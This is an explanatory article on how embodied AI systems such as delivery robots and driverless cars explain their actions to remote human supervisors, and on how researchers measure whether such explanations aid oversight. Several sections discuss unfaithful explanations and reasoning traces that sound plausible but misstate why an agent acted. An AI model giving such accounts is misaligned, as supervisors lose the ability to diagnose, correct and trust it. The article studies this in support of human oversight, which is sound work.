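# What makes an embodied AI system's explanation useful to its human supervisors

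## Robots, their supervisors and what explanations are for

Robots, drones and automated vehicles are embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act in the physical world or a simulation of it. Many of them work under a supervisor, a person who monitors the agent and can approve, stop, redirect or correct it. More and more of them also explain why they did, are doing or will do something. An explanation can be a sentence on a screen, an icon on a map or a movement of the robot's head.

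The final text of the EU Machinery Regulation, from the Council of the EU, lists ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account. Under one of them, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour should, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from a French occupational-safety body, confirms that the health and safety requirements still hold in full after the 2026 changes to EU AI law, although harmonised standards that deal with AI do not exist yet. Manufacturers will therefore soon have to consider how their machines explain planned actions, without an agreed test of whether an explanation is good.

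### One robot, five jobs

A hospital delivery robot is taking blood samples to the laboratory along a straight corridor, the most direct route. Partway along, it slows and turns left into a side passage. Its supervisor sits two floors away with a map, a camera picture and several other robots to look after, and has perhaps five seconds before this one goes through a set of doors. From the desk, the supervisor can't tell whether a bed is blocking the corridor, the robot has mistaken a reflection on a wet floor for an obstacle, or it is using an old map that marks the corridor as closed.

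What the supervisor needs to know depends on which job they are doing. Monitoring means watching the robot and noticing when it departs from what people want. Approving means allowing or refusing an action beforehand, if the robot has to ask before it leaves its usual route. Intervening means stopping or redirecting the robot while it moves. Diagnosing means finding out why it turned, and correcting means changing this trip's route or the map used for every trip so that the robot does the right thing.

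In practice, these jobs are often separate. A supervisor can intervene well without knowing the cause, because "those doors lead to an isolation ward" is reason enough to stop. Diagnosis often happens after the trip. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that returns from an exploration task and is debriefed by its human supervisor. It has to account for the alternatives it considered, the actions it took, where events diverged from the plan and how it adapted. A supervisor couldn't absorb all that in five seconds, but a debriefing allows more time.

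A supervisor can also be right to intervene but make the wrong correction. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists the possible outcomes when a person accepts or overrides an automated system. Most are the expected ones, and they underlie two common measures: the hit rate (the share of correct proposals that the supervisor accepts) and the correct rejection rate (the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor rejects). But the report's table also includes the operator who rightly overrides a wrong plan and then replaces it with another wrong one. An example is the hospital supervisor who sees that the detour is a mistake but sends the robot down a third corridor with a locked door at the end.

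The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. For autonomous mobile machinery, it defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising the machine, and it allows that person to act remotely only to stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. A separate clause on control systems requires that a self-evolving machine can be corrected at all times to keep it safe. The person who can stop the machine may well not be the one who can fix the cause of the problem, and the two may have different questions.

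### What changes when the agent moves

A robot keeps moving while its supervisor reads its explanation, whereas a chatbot user can usually reread a doubtful answer before using it. Human attention is also scarce. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a driverless fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, though the vehicles need help only occasionally and are not all on the road at once.

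Some actions, such as colliding with something or dropping a sample, cannot be undone. Stopping is not always safe either, because a robot that halts in a doorway may block a trolley with a patient on it. This is presumably why the EU rules provide for moving to a safe position as well as stopping.

The supervisor may also see only part of the scene, because a camera on the robot does not show what is round the corner and the picture arrives late. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office in the United States in 2026 found that the delay between vehicle and remote assistant varied between driverless-car companies, and that each company decided for itself how much delay was a safety risk. The EU rules allow remote commands only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works. They also require the information sent to the supervisor to give a "complete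 and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The provision on remote supervision does not mention reasons, which appear only in the ergonomic principle about operators.

A vehicle and its remote supervisor may exchange no more than a question and a one-word answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus with the stop arms still out. There were no crash injuries, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.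 The board had not determined a probable cause when it published the account, so it would be premature to blame the wording of the prompt or the picture on the assistant's screen. Still, the car had correctly stopped before the assistant gave the wrong answer. Companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office replied that a board investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on that.

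An advantage of physical action is that people can watch it. If the delivery robot's display shows that it will take the side passage and it then turns somewhere else, the supervisor can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about the software. This check works better for plans than for reasons. The robot could make the same turn and display "bed in corridor" whether the bed or an old map caused the turn. To find out which, somebody has to move the bed and see whether the robot still turns.

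### Explanation, transparency and confidence

Researchers use the terms for explainability loosely. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers and found "transparency", "explainability", "expressivity", "understandability", "predictability" and "communicability" in the titles, with definitions that largely agreed. All the definitions concerned a robot's inner workings, such as its intent or plan, and involved a human audience. The review itself defines an agent as explainable if its social cues, which include movement as well as speech, let an observer infer how or why it behaves as it does.

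Explanation, transparency and understanding are separate things. An explanation answers a "why" question. Transparency is how much of an agent's goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes its interface shows, whether or not anyone asked. Chen and colleagues instead define an interface as transparent to the extent that it lets an operator comprehend the agent. The first definition is more useful for judging evidence because it leaves open whether the supervisor understood what was on the screen. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report from the US National Academies, also separates transparency from explanation by time. Display transparency helps a person understand what the system is doing now, while explanations mostly give the logic behind something it has already decided.

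A confidence report such as "90% sure" does not explain why the robot turned, and it is ambiguous until someone specifies what the number refers to. The National Academies distinguish four places where uncertainty enters, and all four apply to the delivery robot. The camera image may be poor, the software may have mistaken a curtain for a bed, the bed may be gone in a minute, and even if the robot is right about all of this, the detour may not get the samples to the laboratory any sooner.

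The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the 2014 report. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. SAT applies this account to information about the agent. The first level covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. The second covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent took into account. The third covers the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. A display for the delivery robot could give each level one line.

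| SAT level | What it covers | Line on the supervisor's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, current state, proposed action | Taking blood samples to the laboratory. Turning into the east passage. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Bed across the main corridor. East passage is the shortest open route. |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | Arrival in 6 to 9 minutes, depending on the lift. Samples due within 15. |

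The third line gives a range because people often misread bare probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or limits as an alternative, though they admit the literature is unclear.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not think transparency has to work that way. When time is short, they suggest, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough. That seems right for a supervisor who trusts the robot's perception and only needs to know that the samples will arrive in time. But the arrival estimate rests on the same perception as the turn. If the robot is wrong about where it is, the first and third lines can still look normal, while a glance at the corridor camera would contradict the second. Experiments are needed to find out whether supervisors actually check the camera, and the 2014 report is a design proposal that leaves such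 experiments to others. A follow-up, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), argued that the model needs to become two-way once agents act as teammates, so that the agent also has information about the human.

### True, convincing and trusted

Suppose the robot turned because its old map marks the corridor as closed. The software that writes the display text works from the camera picture, finds a bed in it, and produces "Bed across the main corridor". This text describes the corridor accurately but gives the wrong reason for the robot's turn.

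Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that actually produced the action. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The bed sentence is plausible but not at all faithful, so after a porter moves the bed, the robot takes the detour again the next day. Reasoning traces, the text that some models write before or alongside an action and present as their reasoning, may also be plausible without being faithful.

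Robot researchers have often measured only whether explanations are convincing. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) between people and robots. They counted all eight as having assessed plausibility, but this was a generous standard because any evaluation with human participants qualified. None of the studies had examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning, so the result does not show that the explanations were false.

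Over time, explanations shape a supervisor's mental model, which is their working beliefs about what the agent knows, can do and will do. The hospital supervisor may believe that the robot leaves the main corridor only when something is in the way. That belief could be accurate for a year, then become false when a software update makes the robot avoid crowds at visiting time. The National Academies expect this problem to get worse as systems learn during use, and see it as a main reason to want explanations.

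A good mental model should lead to calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Chen and colleagues argue that people should trust a system less if an interface reveals that it is unreliable, and they explicitly reject treating every rise in trust as a success. Overreliance is accepting the agent's action or advice when it is wrong. A supervisor can overrely by following a bad suggestion despite signs that it is bad, or by not looking because they assume an alarm would have sounded.

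The National Academies cite studies in which explanations risked encouraging overreliance even when they gave the person no meaningful new information. This may be partly because trust has several sources. The committee, drawing on earlier work by John Lee and Katrina See, describes trust that comes from following the system's reasoning, from feeling safe, and from familiar patterns, as when a system talks "like a pilot". A delivery robot whose messages read like those of an experienced porter could win trust by its phrasing alone.

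### Six criteria to test

Six properties could plausibly make an explanation useful to a supervisor: it can be faithful, relevant to the question, understandable, timely, checkable and actionable. Proposing a property means claiming that supervisors do at least one of their jobs better when explanations have it. Any of these claims could be false, or true for one job but not another.

Faithfulness is probably the least negotiable of the six for diagnosis, as the bed and the old map suggest. The case for it is weaker for the five-second decision, because the supervisor who reads about the bed and lets the robot go has made a sound choice based on an unfaithful sentence.

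An explanation is relevant if it answers what the supervisor wanted to know. If a supervisor wonders why the robot left the main corridor, an account of how it ranked the lifts doesn't help. The National Academies borrow the word "soliloquies" for explanations that cover the system's entire thought process, most of which the listener never asked about. Supervisors may be poor judges of whether they understand an explanation. Sado and colleagues report a study by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that people considered good differed from the ones that helped. A stricter test of understanding is to ask the supervisor to predict what the robot will do at the next blocked corridor.

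Specialists disagree about when explanations are useful. The National Academies' committee holds that people generally cannot absorb long explanations under high workload. In fast operations, it expects operators to base decisions on the live display and explanations mainly to improve their mental model for next time. It also records a more pessimistic view that operators in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate the system in real time, so transparency belongs in training and debriefing.

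An explanation is checkable if the supervisor can compare it with evidence that doesn't come from the robot. A supervisor with a corridor camera can check "bed across the main corridor" but not "route cost above threshold". However, a busy supervisor may never check, and may be reassured just because the statement looks checkable. An explanation is actionable if it points to something the supervisor has the power to do. Learning that the map is outdated is of little immediate use to a remote supervisor who may only stop, start or park the robot, but it is very useful to the technician who maintains the map.

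The criteria can also conflict. A fully faithful account of a large neural network's computation would be unreadable, and any version short enough to read in five seconds has to leave most of it out. An experiment that compares a rich display with a bare one changes several of these properties at once, so even a clear improvement does not show which ones the supervisors needed.

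## How to measure whether an explanation helps

Oversight exists to prevent harm, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is hard to measure in a short experiment, because a delivery robot may run for months without hurting anyone or losing a sample. Researchers therefore measure something they can observe more often, from a supervisor's opinion of an explanation to their success in fixing a broken robot. The measures that are easiest to collect are generally the least closely related to oversight.

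Some evaluations involve no supervisor. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) scored a home robot's explanations across 180 combinations of scenario and question. It gave an explanation a point for containing the true cause of the failure or behaviour, and separately recorded whether the explanation contained anything false. Such checks are necessary because satisfaction and good teamwork don't establish that an explanation is faithful. However, they don't show whether reading the explanation would change what anyone does.

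### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Most often, people fill in a questionnaire after the session, rating on a scale how much they agree that, for example, the explanation was complete or the robot is dependable. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three conditions this way. Participants favoured one condition, which they rated as more complete than one of the others and more useful than the other. They also rated the robot as more dependable in that condition, but the evidence for this is weak because the p-value rose from 0.047 to 0.134 after correction for multiple comparisons.

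Ratings can show whether people would tolerate an explanation, which matters because supervisors may switch off a display that irritates them. But ratings are a poor guide to calibrated trust, since a good explanation should sometimes lower them. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of an explanation revealing that the robot did the right thing for the wrong reason. A single rating also covers the whole session, so it can't show whether a supervisor trusts the delivery robot in an empty corridor but doubts it on a wet floor, as a well-calibrated supervisor would.

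Wachowiak and colleagues observe that many trust scales include items that an explanation could not be expected to change, or that do not fit the experiment. Two established robot scales depend on people's memory of the interaction, according to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026). In the online study in *REX* (2024), participants did not supervise a robot, but rated their trust and satisfaction after reading short stories about one that fixed a problem and explained itself. Such ratings may still help a designer choose between wordings.

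### Felt and tested understanding

Researchers often ask people whether they understood the robot, but this only measures opinion. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people rated how well two versions of a robot's eyes helped them perceive, understand and predict its information processing. The new version scored 4.9 on average and the plain one 3.42. People felt they understood the robot much better with the new version, but they could have felt that way even if they predicted it equally badly with both.

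Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, measured how well nursing staff in a working rehabilitation unit understood a robot and how well they thought they understood it. For five weeks, the robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to the phones of 31 staff when it detected a fall, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. The staff answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it does after a closed-door alarm, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The researchers converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

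Nineteen staff members answered the questions immediately before and after a tutorial. On the topics the tutorial covered, felt understanding rose from 0.14 to 0.53 and tested understanding from 0.13 to 0.42. On the topics it left out, felt understanding still rose from 0.16 to 0.41, but tested understanding showed no statistically significant change (0.24 to 0.30). Random guessing among the five options would score 0.20, so the staff had become much more confident about topics on which they were still more or less guessing.

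On questions whose answers the staff had no way to learn, people who had spent longer logged in to the robot's app felt that they understood more (a correlation of 0.30) but scored worse (−0.40). Gebellí and colleagues think this happened because the robot sometimes behaved unintuitively and nothing corrected the staff's assumptions. The correlations come from 67 questionnaires, several of them from the same people, so they are less certain than that number suggests. Even so, a study that had only asked the staff how well they understood the robot would have reported that their understanding improved with use.

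A proper test needs questions with right answers. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, or to say what would have to change for it to act differently. The last question would be the most revealing for the delivery robot. A supervisor who has read "bed across the main corridor" will say that the robot would go straight on if a porter moved the bed. If the old map caused the detour, that answer is wrong, and the test shows both that the supervisor has a false belief and that the explanation was unfaithful.

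Prediction tests can easily give misleading results. If the display already shows the next action, a supervisor can predict it correctly without understanding the robot. Random guesses will also be right half the time when the robot can only turn left or right. Gyevnar and Towers also warn that predicting one step at a time may reveal little about a task that takes hundreds of steps.

People don't always prefer the explanation they understand best. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot helped people steer towards a goal, and two versions of it moved in ways meant to reveal which goal it had inferred. People identified that goal in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderately revealing movement and 99% with the most revealing movement. Yet some preferred the moderate version because the most revealing one felt too assertive.

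Asking supervisors to predict what a robot will do tests something closer to oversight than asking them to rate its explanation, but a supervisor can accurately predict a mistake without recognising it as one. For example, someone who knows that the robot always takes the east passage at noon may not know that the passage leads through an isolation ward.

### How long supervisors look away

Supervisors also show their trust by how long they leave a robot unattended before checking on it. This is neglect tolerance, measured on the supervisor's side. An experimenter can record it without interrupting anybody and track it from minute to minute, for instance after the robot makes an error. It matters in practice because a person supervising several robots has to leave most of them unattended most of the time.

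A supervisor may leave a robot unchecked for a long time because they have good reason to trust it, or because they are bored or busy with another robot. To judge whether the neglect was justified, the experimenter also needs to know how long the robot could have kept working acceptably on its own. An explanation that lengthens the time between checks from 30 seconds to a minute is useful if the robot rarely needs help within ten minutes, but dangerous if it often needs help within 40 seconds.

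### Telling good proposals from bad ones

When an agent asks for approval, experimenters can score the supervisor's decisions. They need to report the hit rate and the correct rejection rate together, as experiments on supervising drones do, because a supervisor who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating oversight as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer.

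Suppose that each proposal leaves the supervisor with some impression of how sound it is, based on the display, the camera and experience. Correct proposals tend to leave better impressions than wrong ones, but the two sets overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, d'. The supervisor accepts any proposal whose impression exceeds some cut-off. The bias, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from two observed rates:

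d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the hit rate, and F is the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means the supervisor cannot tell correct proposals from wrong ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting.

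In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 proposals, 75 correct and 25 wrong. One group of supervisors sees only the proposals, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Correct proposals accepted, of 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong proposals rejected, of 25 | 15 | 14 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 75 | 83 |
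| Sensitivity, d' | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.63 |

Without explanations, F is 0.40, so d' is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.10. With them, F is 0.44 and d' is 1.41 − (−0.15), or about 1.56. A paper could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by eight percentage points and improved supervisors' ability to tell good proposals from bad, even though the supervisors caught one fewer error.

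Both can happen because the cut-off also moved. If the supervisors with explanations had still accepted 80% of the correct proposals, a sensitivity of 1.56 would have let them reject about 19 of the 25 wrong ones. Instead, they became more willing to accept proposals, so the only benefit was that they approved more of the correct ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose rejecting a correct proposal does one unit of harm, perhaps a minute's delay, and accepting a wrong one does 20. Without explanations, the supervisors make 15 needless interventions and miss 10 errors, for a total harm of 15 + 200 = 215. With explanations, they make 6 needless interventions and miss 11 errors, for a total of 6 + 220 = 226. The explanations do more harm than good if a missed error is more than nine times as harmful as a needless intervention.

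At this cost ratio, both groups accept far too many proposals. A supervisor who refused all 100 would incur a cost of only 75. In signal detection theory, the standard rule is to set the cut-off where it maximises the expected payoff, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies this rule to people who work with decision aids. In the equal-width model, the best bias is ln(cost ratio × wrong proposals / correct proposals) / d'. For the group with explanations, that is ln(20 × 25/75) / 1.56, or about 1.2, far above the actual −0.63. At the best cut-offs, the total cost would be about 62 with explanations and 72 without. The explanations in this example therefore contain useful information, and a team could benefit from it by training supervisors to be more suspicious.

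The break-even point also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only one proposal in 100 were wrong and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be 297 times as bad as a needless intervention before the explanations did net harm. The rates might well change, though, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

In a real experiment, a difference of one caught error in 25 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.60 to 0.56, researchers would need about 2,400 wrong proposals in each condition, and more if a few people made all the decisions. With small samples, a supervisor is also more likely to catch every error, which makes F zero and leaves d' without a usable value because z(0) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational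 signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. With this correction, a supervisor who accepts none of 10 wrong proposals gets an F of 0.045, while one who accepts none of five gets 0.083, and so a lower d', even though both caught every error.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this analysis to existing data on people who received AI advice about matters such as skin cancer and fake hotel reviews. The AI also explained its advice in 16 conditions, which covered more than 50,000 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected sensitivity (d') or c. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice that contradicted it 80% of the time, so overreliance was not the main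 problem. None of these people were supervising robots, and most could look at the same picture or text as the AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker. They note that an explanation derived from the case and the recommendation, which adds no new information, could not change that decision-maker's choice. It can only help people digest the information they already have. But a remote supervisor sees only part of the scene, so a robot's explanation could help even an ideal reasoner by supplying missing information.

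Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall in people's payoffs into two losses: one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and one from following it on the wrong occasions. The method requires each person's own judgement before they see the recommendation. This judgement is easy to collect for a skin photograph, but a supervisor with five seconds may not have formed a view of the best route.

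### Getting the robot working again

Experimenters can measure diagnosis and correction most directly by testing whether the supervisor finds the fault and fixes it. They can record whether the person named the true cause, whether the remedy worked, how long it took and whether the fault came back. Checking whether the fault came back is especially informative in the case of the old map, because sending the robot back to the main corridor completes today's delivery but leaves the map uncorrected.

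Success at repair depends on more than the explanation. An experienced technician may fix the robot despite a useless message, and a message that contains the remedy can work without improving anybody's understanding. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, had 60 students take over a telepresence robot whenever it reached an obstacle it could not get around. The robot told them how to steer, in more or less detail. Without a time limit, the most detailed version led to the fewest collisions and wrong movements. But the messages consisted largely of steering instructions, so the students may have done better without knowing any more about the robot's reasons. Because every version included some explanation, the experiment also cannot show whether explaining was better than giving no explanation.

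Speed is especially hard to interpret. In their review, Wallkötter and colleagues found mixed results for efficiency, and they suggest that the time people spend taking in an explanation may cancel out the time it saves. If the explanation is meant to help supervisors catch errors, a slower decision may be a good sign, because the supervisor has stopped to check.

### What to compare with what

Any of these measures can mislead if the comparison is unfair. A study needs a control condition in which the same agent takes the same actions and makes the same mistakes but gives no explanation. Without it, researchers can rank explanations but can't tell whether the best one is better than none.

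A second comparison should replace the explanation with uninformative text of the same length, such as "The robot is carrying out the next part of its delivery using its navigation system." Supervisors may happen to glance at the camera while reading any text, and a talkative robot may seem more competent whatever it says. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) came close to this control. Two simulated robots played a competitive board game, and one explained its moves while the other only announced them. People found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but no more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. Comparing it with a silent robot might have made the explanations seem more beneficial.

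*CoRI* (2025), a study of robots that touch people, used both silence and a scripted message naming the body part the robot was moving towards as baselines. The scripted message is a sensible baseline for a new method, but it is not a placebo because it gives people information. Berger and colleagues reanalysed data with a condition closer to a placebo, in which people saw the AI's answer with a random heatmap over the text. If a real heatmap does no better than a random one, any benefit cannot come from its content.

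The agent also has to be wrong on some trials. Otherwise the best possible supervisor and the most gullible one would get the same score by accepting everything. When the agent is wrong, its explanations should come from the system that would produce them in use, because a researcher writing them by hand may leave clues to the error that a real system would not, or may make them more persuasive than a real system could. The study should ideally also include trials where the action is right but the stated reason is false, as with the old map. If it scores only the approval decision, it will count approval on those trials as a success even when the supervisor missed the false reason.

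### How often researchers measure behaviour

Reviews of the field suggest that researchers still measure people's opinions more often than their behaviour. Wallkötter and colleagues found that studies of explainable embodied agents measured trust more than anything else, mostly through questionnaires and often with scales the researchers had made themselves. Their category of trust includes how willing a person is to agree with the robot's decision, so an explanation could score well while encouraging overreliance. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise report that researchers measure trust more often through questionnaires than through behaviour.

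Robot research as a whole does measure behaviour. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies of robots that use large language models, lists 70 papers with questionnaires, 46 that measured timing or efficiency and 42 that measured accuracy or performance. Many papers appear in more than one of these groups. The counts probably overstate the evidence about oversight, because the review covers far more than explanations and finishing a task quickly is different from catching a robot's error.

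Too few studies test people's understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates how well people feel they understand from how well they understand when tested. Drawing on this survey, Gebellí and colleagues report that most studies measure only one of the two. Gyevnar and Towers find that researchers routinely leave people out when evaluating explanations of agents that learn by trial and error.

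Studies rely on questionnaires partly because they take five minutes, whereas measuring correct rejection requires a working agent, believable errors and many decisions. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum explain that regulators face the same problem. Checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments with real overseers take a lot of resources and would have to cover many different settings.

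## What supervisors ask, when they ask it and how much they can use

Most methods for explaining robots answer the question "why did you do that?" For example, Love and colleagues designed HEXAR on the premise that people ask general "why" questions about a robot's behaviour rather than about a particular component. A supervisor who sees the delivery robot turn left may well ask why, but may also want to know whether it still has all the samples, or what it will do if there is a bed in the side passage too. Even a perfect explanation of the turn would not answer those other two questions.

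### What people want to ask

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people recruited online. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing jobs such as cooking or folding laundry, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down questions about what they had seen and other questions they thought such a robot should be able to answer, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second researcher sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them.

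The table shows how common each category was, with made-up examples for the delivery robot.

| Category | Share of questions | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what it did | 21.4% | Which lift did you take? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you carry two boxes at once? |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | Did anything go wrong on the way? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you leave the main corridor? |
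| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Is the main corridor clear now? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did the trip take? |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How did you know there was a bed there? |
| Mental state | 6.2% | What do you understand by "urgent"? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What will you do if the lift is out of order? |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you choose between the two passages? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Where are you going next? |
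| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you detect obstacles? |

Only about one question in ten was a "why" question, and 28% of those named an alternative that the robot could have chosen, as a contrastive explanation requires. People also asked about reasons using "how did you know" and "how did you decide". Together with the "why" questions, these made up about 22% of the total, slightly more than the questions about what the robot did. These results partly support HEXAR's premise, since people rarely asked about technical components, but they asked about many other things besides reasons.

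People gave the highest importance ratings to questions about potential issues, such as how the robot would cope with a difficulty or make sure it was doing the job correctly. These questions averaged 4.01 after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower (3.53). The difference between potential issues and "why" questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half a point, and every category scored above 3.5. People rated only the questions they had written, so the scores do not show how everyone would rank the same list.

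The ranking makes sense for someone who has to decide how long to leave a robot alone. Knowing what the delivery robot will do if the lift breaks down helps with that decision, while knowing why it turned left ten minutes ago may not.

The frequencies poorly predict what supervisors will ask. Participants had to write questions whether or not they had any, and were told to write ones that would make the robot explain itself. The videos came from robot demonstrations, and the scenarios included few failures. Only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, and none were responsible for the robots they saw.

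What people asked also depended on what they could already see. Questions about details of what the robot did made up 36% of the total after a written report but 16% after a video. A supervisor who debriefs the delivery robot at the end of a shift is more like the people who read the report, while one watching a live camera feed is more like those who saw the video. Experience may matter too, as the 24 people who reported more experience with robots asked less about what the robot did or the state of the room, and more about potential issues and how the robot made decisions. This group is small but probably the closest in the dataset to working supervisors.

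A robot also needs the right records to answer these questions truthfully. "Was the main corridor clear?" requires a stored observation of the corridor, and "can you carry two boxes?" requires a list of abilities or some way to predict them. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without such data, a language model may make up a plausible answer. A robot that fluently answers all 12 kinds of question could therefore give less faithful explanations than one that answers only three.

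### Errors, surprise and the wish to know why

People value "why" explanations more when something has gone wrong. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The online materials, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, list the types of situation as successes, errors, inabilities, uncertainty, inefficient behaviour, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

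This need not conflict with the low importance of "why" questions in the dataset, because the two studies compared different things. The 2024 study compared explaining with other responses, such as apologising, mostly after something had gone wrong. The dataset compared "why" questions with other questions, mostly after the robot had succeeded. Supervisors may have little use for reasons when the robot is working normally but want them badly when it fails, for example by dropping a sample.

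People may still want an explanation when a robot's movements hint at why it failed. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup because, unknown to them, the cup was slightly out of reach. In some versions the robot's movements gave more information about the cause, and in half of them it also shook its head. Viewers wanted an explanation in every version. The hints also raised new questions. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, people wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and when it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do.

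*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) measured how surprise relates to wanting an explanation. In the study, 33 people read about unexpected actions by a kitchen robot, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. They rated their surprise at each action on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If someone had an even chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise would raise it to about 77%. The interval is probably too narrow because the analysis appears to treat the 120 answers as independent, although they came from only 33 people.

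Wang and colleagues turn this finding into a rule. The robot keeps a list of the actions that a person expects to follow each other. It explains any action that isn't on the list, then adds it so that it won't be explained again. This spares people repetition, but it could be dangerous for oversight. The delivery robot would explain its first detour and then take the same detour every day without explaining it, even if the cause was an old map.

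Surprise is also an unreliable trigger because the supervisor has to be watching and know what is normal. A new supervisor may be surprised by a harmless detour, while an experienced one may see nothing odd about a robot taking its usual route at its usual speed into a ward that closed to visitors an hour ago. In *When, What, and How to Explain?*, Wachowiak explores using eye gaze and other cues to detect when someone is confused, so that the robot can explain without being asked. But a supervisor who is watching another robot's camera won't show confusion about this one.

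All these studies measured what people wanted after watching a robot or reading about one. None tested whether explaining at moments of surprise helps supervisors make better decisions.

### How much to say

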